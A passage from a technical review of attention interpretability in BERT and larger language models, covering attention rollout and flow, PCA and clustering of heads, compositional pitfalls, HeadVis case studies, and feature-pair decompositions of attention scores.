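Bhardwaj and colleagues also tried to make attention weights easier to identify by shrinking the keys. In one-layer classifiers, single-entry keys gave higher accuracy than 64-entry keys on all ten of their text tasks, for example 0.884 against 0.803 on film reviews. These models were small and trained from scratch, so a pretrained BERT might well lose accuracy from the same change.

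### Weight and contribution

Even the weights the model used can mislead, because a head multiplies each weight by a value vector. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.09 to the output. A weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 adds one of length 0.5, over five times as long, although a heat map of the weights would show the first word nine times as strongly.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measured the length of the weighted vector,

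$$\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert,$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight that token i puts on token j, and $f(x_j)$ is token j's value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it. In BERT-base, the lengths of $f(x)$ typically varied by about 22% around a head's average. In one head in layer 2, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

The biggest differences involved special tokens. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for [SEP], −0.34 for [CLS] and −0.25 for commas and full stops, so the tokens that stand out most in a heat map often added little. For all other tokens, the correlation was −0.06. Weights therefore don't systematically overstate the contribution of ordinary words, but a particular word's weight can still be far from its contribution.

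BERT also seems to reduce the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors. Rarity had a rank correlation of 0.75 with vector length but only 0.06 with attention weight. This could help explain why Garcia-Silva and Gomez-Perez found commas, full stops and words such as "of" near the top of their attention rankings. Ranking by vector length would probably have moved many of them down.

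Length is a better measure than weight, but it ignores direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out, and a long vector may have no effect on the label at all. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, studied a one-layer classifier simple enough to calculate each token's effect exactly. Its score is a sum over tokens, and token t contributes

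$$c_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \alpha_t^{(i)}\, W^{(i)} v_t^{(i)},$$

where K is the number of heads, $\alpha_t^{(i)}$ is the weight from [CLS] in head i, $v_t^{(i)}$ is the value vector, and $W^{(i)}$ contains the output weights for that head. The attention weight is always positive, but the contribution can be negative. In one of their reviews, attention ranked "popular" first, whether they averaged the heads or took the maximum. The gradient methods and LIME all disagreed with that ranking. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that such methods give more useful information than attention weights, although their proofs cover only this one-layer model.

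### How words blur with depth

From the second layer on, the vectors that a head weights also contain information from other words, so a column labelled "nodules" no longer represents that word alone.

Brunner and colleagues estimated this mixing in BERT-base, using sentence pairs that averaged 58 tokens. For each position, they measured how sensitive its vector was to small changes in each input token, then converted the sensitivities into shares. The median share from the position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. The rest came mostly from nearby tokens. At 30% of positions in the last two layers, a different token had the largest share.

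A learned linear map, followed by a search for the most similar input token in the same text, still identified 93% of the original tokens from their last-layer vectors. So you can usually tell from a late vector at "nodules" which word was there, even though most of the vector's sensitivity is to the surrounding words.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to trace attention back to the input words. Their first method, attention rollout, averages the heads in each layer. It then averages the result with the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, to account for the residual connection. Finally, it multiplies the layers together:

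$$R = \hat{A}_L \hat{A}_{L-1} \cdots \hat{A}_1, \qquad \hat{A}_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_\ell + I)$$

For example, take the two tokens "no" and "nodules", in that order, and two layers:

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.6 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

Averaging each with I gives

$$\hat{A}_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{A}_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \hat{A}_2\hat{A}_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0.36 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

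In layer 2, "nodules" puts 0.2 of its attention on "no", but rollout gives "no" a share of 0.36. The position of "no" contributes 0.09 of this share directly, and the position of "nodules", which had already taken in some of "no" in layer 1, contributes the other 0.27.

The second method, attention flow, treats the same adjusted weights as pipe capacities and calculates the most that could flow from a late position to each input word. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the route. In the example, "nodules" could receive 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 from "no" and 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 from itself, which don't sum to one. Flow is also much slower to compute, since its running time grows with the fourth power of the text's length, compared with the square for rollout.

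Abnar and Zuidema compared each method's [CLS] row in the last layer with two other measures of importance: the effect of replacing a word with an unknown token, and the gradient. They used a small six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, and DistilBERT, a compressed BERT, fine-tuned to classify film reviews. The average rank correlations were:

| Method | Verb task, replacement | Verb task, gradient | Film reviews, gradient |
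|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flow | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

Tracing attention back clearly helped on the verb task. But the first layer's raw attention already correlated at 0.69 with the replacement scores, so much of the gain came from avoiding the blurred later layers. On film reviews, the task most like document classification, all three methods were close to useless by this measure.

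This isn't surprising given rollout's assumptions. Its factor of one half means each word keeps at least half of itself after the first layer, while Brunner and colleagues' sensitivity measure put the median share at 30.6%. The two measures differ, but the one half is a convention rather than a measurement of the model. Rollout also ignores the feed-forward steps and treats weights as contributions, so it counts attention sinks in full. If every word puts 0.6 on [SEP] in five layers, and [SEP] attends only to itself, those layers alone assign 83% of each word's rollout to [SEP], however short [SEP]'s value vectors are.

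Rollout also does not use the label. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that it estimates what reaches [CLS] regardless of which class scores highest. If one model predicted both "abnormal" and "small vessel disease", a radiology report would therefore get the same map for each. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses the method more cautiously, and uses words such as "influence" only for the rollout calculation, not for what happens to the hidden states.

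Attention flow has a somewhat better theoretical basis. Lopardo and colleagues cite a proof that attention flows, unlike raw attention weights, are Shapley values, at least within a layer. SHAP relies on Shapley values to divide credit. Here, though, they divide the flow through the attention graph, and the proof doesn't show that this flow determines the prediction.

### Whether attention patterns reveal an algorithm

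People also read attention patterns to learn what procedure a model follows. For instance, a head that links "lesions" to "non" suggests that the model has a step for handling negation. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, tested this kind of inference on a task with a known solution. They trained transformers on strings of nested brackets such as "[()]" (a Dyck language), with limited nesting depth. To predict the next closing bracket, a program would normally keep a list of open brackets and look up the most recent one. An interpretable head would put its weight on that bracket.

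Wen and colleagues proved that a model can solve the task without such a head. They considered two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth. Under some technical conditions, such a model predicts optimally at every length only if the two brackets in each matched pair cancel each other out in the second layer's attention output. This condition is also sufficient if the first-layer vectors are suitable and the feed-forward network is large enough.

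Many attention patterns meet this condition, including equal weights on every token. In "[()", the vectors for "(" and ")" cancel, leaving "[" as the only open bracket, so the feed-forward network can identify "]" as a possible next token. The model tracks the open brackets in its value vectors, even though its attention pattern is flat.

Wen and colleagues also found variation among trained models. They trained two-layer models from 40 random starting points, and these models were at least 97% accurate. The average squared difference between their attention matrices on one string was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random matrices. When they fixed the first layer to pass on only type and depth, the difference dropped to 0.24. So the variation depends a lot on the architecture, and these experiments don't show how large it would be in a BERT that starts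 from pretrained weights.

A further theorem shows that two models pruned from a sufficiently large random transformer can share any one learned weight matrix and still behave differently. This rules out identifying a model from one matrix alone, but not studying all the parts together, and Wen and colleagues accept that interpretable patterns can emerge.

*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) reports that training on an artificial prediction task consistently led attention to concentrate on a few positions, even though spreading it over many would have fit the data equally well. A theorem that many solutions exist therefore doesn't establish which one training will find.

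Lopardo and colleagues summarise the result closest to document classification, which concerns how transformers learn topics from Wikipedia and artificial documents. Even with equal attention weights, a model could come close to the best possible loss because its token vectors encoded the topics. Many domain tasks are similar, since "species" and "gene" indicate biology wherever they appear in an abstract. Retraining with equal weights, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did, directly tests whether a task needs a learned attention pattern.

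## Summarising attention with principal components and clusters

BERT-base produces 36 million attention weights for a 500-token report, which is too many to read, so researchers often compress them first. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces a large table of numbers with a few new columns, called components, that keep as much of the table's variation as possible. Clustering groups similar items, such as attention heads with similar patterns. Neither method uses the labels that the classifier predicts, so both are easy to run on any model, but the largest variation in attention is often unrelated to the label.

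PCA starts from a table X with, for example, one row per document and one column per measurement. It subtracts each column's average, then looks for the weighted sum of columns that varies most from row to row:

$$w_1 = \arg\max_{\lVert w \rVert = 1} \mathrm{Var}(Xw)$$

The vector $w_1$ is the direction of the first component, and $Xw_1$ gives each document's score on it. Each later component has the largest variance among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Software usually finds the components through a singular value decomposition of the table, in which a component's variance is proportional to the square of its singular value. People then typically plot the documents on the first two components and look for groups.

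### Getting attention into one table

PCA compares numbers within a column of its input, so each column has to mean the same thing in every row. Attention matrices don't meet this condition, because their size depends on the length of the text. Even when two reports have the same length, the cell in row 12 and column 7 of the matrix may link "nodules" to "no" in one report and "scan" to "the" in the other.

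One way round this is to cut or pad all texts to the same length and give each cell of the attention matrix its own column. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) did this with BERT's attention scores on Wikipedia in *Eigen Analysis of Self-Attention and its Reconstruction from Partial Computation*. At 128 tokens, each matrix becomes a row of 16,384 numbers. At BERT's maximum length of 512 tokens, the table of covariances between columns would have about 68 billion entries, which they considered too many to compute.

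The scores compressed very well, with 200 components accounting for over 90% of their total sum of squares. This total includes the average pattern, because the team didn't subtract column averages. The leading components were mostly shifted diagonals, meaning attention to tokens a fixed distance away. Columns defined by position can capture this pattern, but they miss attention to a particular word, because the word's position varies. The components were also much the same across layers, model sizes and datasets. That suited the team's goal of saving computation, but a pattern found in every dataset does little to explain why a classifier called one report abnormal. The [CLS] row, which matters most to a classifier, was harder to compress than the rows of ordinary tokens.

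Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025) saw the same loss in *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* when they added up BERT's attention maps over many 128-token texts. The sums showed little except a diagonal, sometimes shifted by one token. The last layers' attention to full stops and commas blurred because these appear at different positions in each text. Attention to "no" would blur for the same reason.

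A second approach describes each head by a few statistics, such as its share of attention on [SEP] or its average distance between tokens. BERT-base has 144 heads, so each statistic gives 144 columns for a document of any length. These statistics don't record which words received the attention, and some hardly change between documents. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, calculated each head's share of the total attention in 67 language models. They multiplied each weight by the length of the vector that the head adds for that token, because otherwise every head would have the same total. The ranking of heads from a single document had an average correlation of 0.95 with the same model's ranking over its other documents. A PCA of these totals would therefore describe the model much more than the text, although small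 differences between documents could still be related to the label.

Summing over heads instead, to get one total per token, gave the opposite result. Each model's totals had an average correlation of 0.87 with those of the other models on the same document, but only 0.02 with those on a different document. Since 67 models with different designs and training data agree on these totals, they probably reflect the text more than how any one model reaches a decision.

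The third approach uses one column per vocabulary word and fills it with the average attention the word receives, much as Garcia-Silva and Gomez-Perez did for their word rankings. The columns now have a clear meaning, but they no longer show which word attended to which, so the link between "no" and "nodules" is lost. Most words are missing from most documents. If the analyst fills those cells with zeros, a report without the word "no" gets the same value as one whose "no" received no attention, and PCA partly reflects which words occur.

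Grouping words into broad categories leaves fewer empty cells. In *A Study on How Attention Scores in the BERT Model are Aware*, Jang, Byun and Shin (2024) found which word each word attended to most, then counted how often it was a content word or a function word. When they fine-tuned BERT to judge whether sentences were grammatical, their index for function words rose from 0.38 to 0.73. The method works for texts with entirely different vocabularies. But "no" would normally count as a function word, like "the", so the categories are too broad to show whether a radiology classifier attends to negation.

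### A worked example

Suppose these problems are solved, and a table contains just two columns that mean the same thing in every document. They give the weights that [CLS] puts on [SEP] and on "no" in one head:

| Document | Class | [SEP] | "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 2 | A | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 3 | B | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| 4 | B | 0.50 | 0.06 |

The column averages are 0.70 and 0.04. After subtracting them, the [SEP] values are 0.2, −0.2, 0.2 and −0.2, and the "no" values are −0.02, −0.02, 0.02 and 0.02. The variances are 0.04 and 0.0004, and the covariance is zero, so the two components are the two original columns.

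The first component is the [SEP] column, with 0.04 / 0.0404 = 99% of the variance. It doesn't distinguish the classes, because each class has one document at 0.2 and one at −0.2. The second component, the "no" column, has only 1% of the variance but separates the classes perfectly. Analysts often keep just enough components to reach 90% or 95% of the variance, which here would mean discarding the second component.

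The numbers are invented, but the imbalance is realistic, since Kovaleva and colleagues found that negation words get negligible attention compared with special tokens. There is also some evidence that sinks dominate the leading directions of variance inside current models. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, studied the output of the attention layers in a one-billion-parameter Qwen model on sixteen 512-token texts. They point out that if the value vectors had no preferred direction, the covariance between token positions would be proportional to

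$$AA^{T} = \sum_j a_j a_j^{T},$$

where $a_j$ is column j of the attention matrix. A sink's column has by far the largest entries, so it contributes the largest term. In the real model, the leading direction was often closely aligned with the sinks' columns, far above the level expected by chance, which was at most 1.6%. This concerns variation between tokens within a text, so it supports the example only indirectly.

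A component that separates the classes is weak evidence of how the classifier works. With four documents, two in each class, a random score would separate the classes perfectly one time in three. A real table might yield 144 components, so a component chosen from among them because it matches the labels needs to be checked on new documents. Even if it passes, it may only reflect that the word "no" occurs more often in class B, which can be true whether or not the classifier uses that word.

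### Components with nearly equal variance

When columns are on different scales, the usual fix is to divide each one by its standard deviation. This changes the result. *Seven confluence principles*, a study of methods for calculating atomic charges, points out that PCA on unscaled columns depends on their units. After scaling, both columns in the example contain only 1 and −1, so [SEP] no longer dominates.

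However, the two components now have exactly the same variance. *Seven confluence principles* notes that any rotation of them is then equally good, so PCA could return any mixture of "no" and [SEP] instead of the "no" column. Real data rarely produce an exact tie, but when the variances are close, tiny differences in the data determine the directions.

For example, raise the weight on "no" in document 1 from 0.020 to 0.021 and standardise again. The two columns now have a slight positive correlation, and the first component becomes their sum. Make the same change in document 2 instead, and the correlation becomes slightly negative, so the first component becomes their difference. The scores are approximately:

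| Document | Class | Sum of columns | [SEP] minus "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 1.4 |
| 2 | A | −1.4 | 0 |
| 3 | B | 1.4 | 0 |
| 4 | B | 0 | −1.4 |

Changing one weight by 0.001 has turned the first component by 90 degrees. In both versions, one document from each class scores about zero, so neither component separates the classes by itself. The "no" column still does, but standardising has mixed it with the useless column.

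The plane that contains both components is stable, and a scatter plot would still show that a slanted line can separate the classes. But an analyst can't give each axis its own meaning, such as "the negation component". Repeating the PCA on random subsets of the documents would expose this problem, because the directions would change from one subset to the next.

### Weights that must sum to one

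Attention weights are shares of a fixed total, so when one goes up, at least one other has to go down. As *Complex thinking and social entrepreneurship* explains for shares in general, this pushes correlations towards negative values even when the underlying quantities are unrelated. PCA works from these correlations or covariances, so it can find a component that is mostly a consequence of the fixed total.

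The problem is much older than attention. *Proportionality*, a paper on molecular biology data, traces it to the statistician Karl Pearson, who called it "spurious correlation". If X, Y and Z are independent, X/Z and Y/Z are still correlated because they share a divisor. The weights in an attention row also share a divisor, the total in the softmax.

The correlations also depend on which tokens the analyst keeps. Here are the weights in three reports, before and after deleting [SEP] and rescaling:

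| [SEP] | "no" | "nodules" | "no", rescaled | "nodules", rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

With [SEP] included, "no" and "nodules" have a correlation of 0.97, because both rise when [SEP] falls. Deleting [SEP] changes the correlation to −1, because the two remaining shares sum to one and can only move in opposite directions. This reverses the relationship that PCA is supposed to summarise. *Mineral–nutrient relationships in African soils* describes the same inconsistency between a full set of soil components and a subset.

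Statisticians who work with shares usually analyse log-ratios instead. The version that *A Log-Ratio Biplot Approach for Exploring Genetic Relatedness* uses before PCA divides each share by the geometric mean of its row, g(x), and takes the logarithm:

$$\mathrm{clr}(x)_i = \ln\frac{x_i}{g(x)}$$

The ratio between two words' weights doesn't depend on the row's total. In the first report, "no" has 1.5 times the weight of "nodules" with or without [SEP].

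For a single head's unmerged attention weights, this calculation gives each attention score minus the average score in its row, because the logarithm undoes the exponential in the softmax and the shared total cancels. Anyone who has the scores can therefore calculate this directly, without the weights. Subtracting the row average matters because adding the same number to every score in a row doesn't change the weights, so PCA on the raw scores could pick up variation that has no effect on the model.

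A drawback of log-ratios is that very small weights count as much as large ones. The difference between 0.0001 and 0.0003 is as big on this scale as the difference between 0.1 and 0.3. Log-ratios also don't make PCA any more sensitive to the labels. If the worked example has a third column for the rest of each document's weight (0.08, 0.48, 0.04 and 0.44), PCA on the log-ratios still puts 85% of the variance in a component that mixes the classes. The component that separates them has 15%, which is better than 1%, but someone who looked only at the first component would still miss the separation.

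### Sorting heads into types

Clustering heads avoids part of the problem with clustering documents, because two heads that process the same text produce matrices with the same rows and columns, so their weights can be compared directly. Clark and colleagues measured the distance between two BERT heads by adding up the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their rows over all tokens. They then placed the heads on a two-dimensional map that preserved these distances as closely as possible.

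Kovaleva and colleagues had identified five patterns by eye: vertical stripes, diagonals, a mixture of both, blocks within each of two sentences, and maps with no fixed structure. In *How Far Does BERT Look At*, Guan, Leng and Li (2020) found similar types without hand labels. They described each of the 384 heads in a BERT-large model by 21 numbers, averaged over 1,000 texts. Sixteen measured attention to tokens at different distances, one measured each token's attention to itself, and four measured attention to [CLS], [SEP], commas and full stops.

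They sorted the heads into four groups with k-means, a method that assigns each item to the nearest of a chosen number of centres and keeps moving the centres until the groups settle. They then removed each group from the model, which answers questions about a passage, or replaced its weights with equal ones. The unaltered model answered 82.9% of questions correctly:

| Group | Share of heads | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with equal weights |
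|---|---|---|---|
| Dense (spread over distant tokens) | 26% | 79.9% | 74.7% |
| Diagonal (nearby tokens) | 26% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Dense and vertical | 34% | 73.3% | 9.1% |
| Vertical (special tokens, punctuation) | 13% | 81.4% | 53.2% |

The diagonal heads clearly matter most for this task. Removing the vertical heads barely affected performance, but giving them equal attention weights lowered it a lot. This fits the idea that a head attends to a sink when it has nothing to add, since equal weights would make it add an average of all the words. Guan and colleagues didn't remove the same number of randomly chosen heads for comparison, so it's hard to say how much of each loss comes from the type of head and how much from the number of heads in the group.

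The number of groups is partly a matter of judgement. When Guan and colleagues repeated the clustering on random halves of the data, about 96% of heads stayed in the same group. But the results were also stable with three or five groups, and they chose four because people could tell those patterns apart. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), which studied a model of protein sequences, used three clusters because they were easier to interpret, though one standard criterion favoured three and another favoured two. These choices are reasonable, but they mean that readable clusters are not independent evidence that heads fall into those types. Putelli and colleagues' groups of heads, from work on radiology reports, similarly depended on cutoffs chosen by eye.

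Averaging over many texts also hides heads that behave differently from text to text. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) avoided this by clustering each head's individual attention maps. They studied three StarCoder2 models, with 3 to 15 billion parameters, filling gaps in Java code. They cut every input to 256 tokens and trained an image model to compress the maps. This worked only after they took logarithms of the weights, because a few heavily attended tokens otherwise dominated. Some heads produced only a few kinds of map, while others produced many, especially in the later layers of the 7-billion-parameter model.

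Using only the cluster that each head's map fell into, a separate classifier predicted whether the model had filled the gap correctly with 55% to 70% accuracy, depending on the task, where guessing would give 50%. Switching off a few of the heads that mattered most to this classifier improved the model's results, in the best case by 271 correct answers on 2,000 examples, or 13.6 percentage points. But the model had originally got half of those examples wrong. In normal use, a good model has fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to lose, so the gain could be smaller or even negative. Switching off heads associated with correct answers helped as well as switching off heads associated with errors, so the association didn't show what the heads were doing. Katzy and colleagues describe their method as a way to find patterns that deserve closer study, and they leave the explanations to other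 methods.

### PCA on how heads respond to data

PCA can also summarise how a head responds to different kinds of text. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for a language model with only 3 million parameters and two layers of eight heads each. They asked how each head would respond if the training data shifted slightly towards another corpus, such as computer code or legal text.

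To estimate this, they made many small random changes to one head's parameters and recorded two things: the change in the model's overall loss (its average prediction error), and the loss on a particular token y after a context x. The response, which they call a susceptibility, is

$$\chi_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi,\ \ell_{xy} - L\big),$$

where φ is the change in overall loss caused by changing the head, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on this token, and L is the overall loss. After standardisation, a negative value means that changes which make the model worse overall also tend to make this token less likely, so the head probably helps to predict it. A positive value suggests that the head works against this prediction.

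The team sampled 20,000 tokens from each corpus and made a table with one row per token and one column per head. Every row has the same columns, so the problem of matching cells between documents doesn't arise. They ran PCA separately for each layer:

| Component | Variance, first layer | Variance, second layer | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | Where words start and end |
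| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | Repeated sequences |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Closing brackets, less clearly |

All heads responded in much the same way on the first component, so it doesn't help to tell them apart. The second component separated the other heads from the induction circuit, a known group of heads that continue sequences that have appeared before. For example, after "Prior Art" has occurred once, they help to predict "Art" the next time "Prior" appears. As in the worked example, the interesting difference was in a component with very little variance.

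The result held in all four models the team trained from different starting points, so it is unlikely to be noise. But the team recognised the circuit because earlier experiments had already identified its heads. In an unfamiliar model, a researcher would have to decide which of the tiny components to investigate, and the variance figures would not help.

Two follow-up papers use the same kind of table. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps the responses at different stages of training with UMAP, which tries to place similar items close together on a flat map. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) limits the earlier conclusions to "very small language models" and uses UMAP only for illustration.

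### HeadVis and a head with three behaviours

The most detailed recent use of PCA on heads is in *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *HeadVis* introduces an interactive tool for studying single heads and describes its use on Claude Haiku 3.5. A user picks a head, browses texts in which it attends strongly to something, and guesses what the head does. The tool can also break an attention score down into pairs of features, which are directions in the model's internal activations that represent recognisable properties of the text.

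Their simplest case was an induction head that matched sounds. In a poem, the head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The main pair of features represented an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copied the line break, as an ordinary induction head copies the next word. Other heads matched opposites, family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or words across languages.

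HeadVis takes the pairs of tokens for which a head's output is largest and collects three vectors for each pair: the query, the key, and the attended token's contribution to the output, weighted by attention. It then runs PCA on each set of vectors rather than on attention matrices. A head's query vectors have the same number of entries in every document, so each column has a consistent meaning. Because HeadVis uses only the pairs with the largest outputs, the plot could miss something the head does more weakly.

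The team applied this to an early-layer head that a previous study had linked to line width. That study found that the head helps calculate the length of the current line by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues saw two more behaviours in a broader range of text. When the tokenizer splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", the head attends from "776" to "1". When the tokenizer splits a long word such as "interpretability", the head attends from "ability" to "interpret".

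The team coloured the points using simple rules based on the tokens, not the PCA results. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the queries, the keys and the outputs, which made the team fairly confident that one head performs several unrelated jobs. This is a problem for methods that give each head a single type, because averaging over many texts would blend all three jobs into one profile.

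But the clusters didn't fully describe the behaviours. When the team tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, although the tokenizer splits years up to 1999 in the same way. Neither the attention patterns nor the breakdown into features had shown this limit. Someone who had labelled the cluster "years" would have wrongly expected strong attention for 1990.

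### A cloud without clusters

The same method gave no such separation for a middle-layer head that had seemed to select answers to multiple-choice questions. Its queries, keys and outputs each formed one continuous cloud. None of the texts with the strongest attention contained a multiple-choice question.

A single cloud could mean that the head does one thing, or that it does several things that PCA can't separate, so the team examined features. The features differed between a multiple-choice question, code that classifies sentiment, and a two-person dialogue, but they had similar roles. Features at the attended token marked some content as relevant, and features at the current token indicated that the model was about to produce such content. The head then copied the relevant content.

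The team also checked how the head's key matrix transforms the feature for "correct answer". The transformation brought several other features for relevant content close to it, though they had been nearly perpendicular before. When the team did the same check for the line-width head, using a feature for years, they found only other features for years. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single, very general behaviour, but they looked at only a handful of examples and aren't fully convinced. They also lack a description of the behaviour precise enough to test on every text.

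Luger and colleagues therefore use PCA to form hypotheses, not to test them. PCA shows only the few directions with the most variance, and these may not affect the attention score, so two groups could look separate on the plot even though the head treats them alike. Behaviours that overlap on the plot may also be separate in directions it leaves out. The researchers point out that a head could in principle be built to make PCA as misleading as possible, though they have found it a useful starting point in practice. A more direct test of the line-width head, which they haven't done yet, would be to split it into three heads, one for each behaviour, and check that together these reproduce the original's output.

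### Why a head attended to "a"

Luger and colleagues' last case shows why even a correct summary of the attended words can mislead. Another middle-layer head mostly attended between places, people and teams, but the pairings looked odd. In one text it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks", but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for. In test sentences, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than to Modrić, who did play for Real Madrid, and from "Europe" to Zambia in a list of otherwise European countries.

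The team suspected that the head attends most to the item that doesn't belong. To test this, they wrote 185 sentences that each described five cities as being in one country, although one was in another. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four, compared with 20% by chance. The head's queries and keys explain this. A country's query points away from the keys of its own cities, with an average cosine similarity of −0.47, and is almost perpendicular to those of foreign cities, at 0.01. Before the head's matrices transform them, the vectors for a country and its own cities are somewhat similar, at 0.17, so the head reverses the relationship.

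In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head's attention weight of 0.87 from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to "a" (in "we've had a real laugh") still made no sense. The breakdown into features showed that the position of "a" contained information about Zambia. An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", a Zambian charity named earlier in the text, and had stored that information at "a". The later head then responded to the mismatch between Ivory Coast and Zambia.

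To test this, the team replaced "Ivory Coast" in the text with other place names. The weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08 with "Zambia" and to 0.10 with "Lusaka", the Zambian capital. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27. These results support the explanation, but Ivory Coast's 0.87 is so far above the median that something else probably contributes too. The team also found many texts in which the head's attention didn't clearly fit the pattern, so they regard the pattern as only part of what the head does.

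A heat map would show this weight correctly but mislead the reader, because the word "a" has nothing to do with Zambia. A table of average weights by vocabulary word would include the 0.87 in the average for "a", and a table without stop words would omit it. PCA on either table couldn't recover the connection to Zambia, because neither contains the information that the earlier head stored at that position.

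## Explaining attention through features inside the model

Luger and colleagues explained the attention weight on "a" by looking at what the model had stored at that position instead of at the word. A token's vector is roughly a sum of features, each representing a property of the text. An attention score compares two such vectors, so it splits into a sum over pairs of features, one from each token. The largest pairs can suggest why a head attended to a word, which an attention weight can't do. Nearly all of this work concerns general language models, and the closest examples in domain text come from medical coding.

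### From pairs of words to pairs of features

Suppose one token has the vector x and supplies the query, and another has the vector y and supplies the key. Leaving out the division by √d, the attention score is

$$s = x^{T} W y, \qquad W = W_Q^{T} W_K,$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the learned matrices that produce the head's queries and keys. If x is a sum of features $f_m$ with strengths $a_m$, and y is a sum of features $f_n$ with strengths $b_n$, then

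$$s = \sum_{m}\sum_{n} a_m\, b_n \,\big(f_m^{T} W f_n\big).$$

The number in brackets measures how strongly the head responds to that pair of features. It is the same for every document, and only the strengths of the features change with the text.

Here is an invented example for a head that attends from "nodules" to "no":

| Feature at "nodules" (strength) | Feature at "no" (strength) | Head's response | Contribution |
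|---|---|---|---|
| Finding (2) | Negation (3) | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Finding (2) | Start of sentence (1) | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Plural noun (1) | Negation (3) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Plural noun (1) | Start of sentence (1) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The contributions add up to a score of 9, but without the negation feature the score would be −0.6. The head is therefore responding to a denied finding rather than to the first word of a sentence, a difference that a heat map would not show.

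### Multiple-choice answers and yellow bananas

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. To find the features, they trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that approximate each token's vector as a sum of a few features from a long list. Each vector equals this sum plus a constant part and an unexplained remainder. The team multiplied out all these parts to get products that add up to the exact score, then sorted the products by size. They also calculated how much each head contributed to the effect of one feature on another, to find the heads worth examining.

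One prompt asked when World War II ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The team's earlier method had shown only that the model answered "B" because of information from the "B" token. The new breakdown showed that a fairly small set of heads responded to a "correct answer" feature at the tokens of option B. Some of this response came from the constant part of the query, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any text. The tendency is stronger when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer.

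To test this, the team weakened the "correct answer" feature on option B and added it to one of the wrong options, which changed the model's answer. They couldn't fully explain how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because the unexplained remainder hid the inputs that came from other tokens.

In the other case, the model had to say whether "The color of a banana is yellow" was true. One set of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another set did so when they didn't. The yellow and banana features together raised the first set's attention scores and lowered the second's, while the red and banana features did the reverse. The team had expected the model to recall a banana's colour and compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of this.

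Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". A heat map averaged over both sets of heads might look much the same for a true statement and a false one, because some heads attend to "banana" in both cases.

### Competition, remainders and backup heads

The breakdown explains attention scores but not attention weights, because the softmax makes each token's weight depend on the other tokens' scores. In the "no nodules" example, the same score of 9 gives "no" a weight of 0.73 if the only other token scores 8, but 0.05 if that token scores 12. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the breakdown for every other token, but they have to look for the important ones by hand.

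In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) instead break down the difference between a token's score and the average score of the other tokens. This accounts for competition between tokens, but an average can hide a single strong competitor. In a 500-token report, one token with a very high score could take most of the attention weight while barely changing the average.

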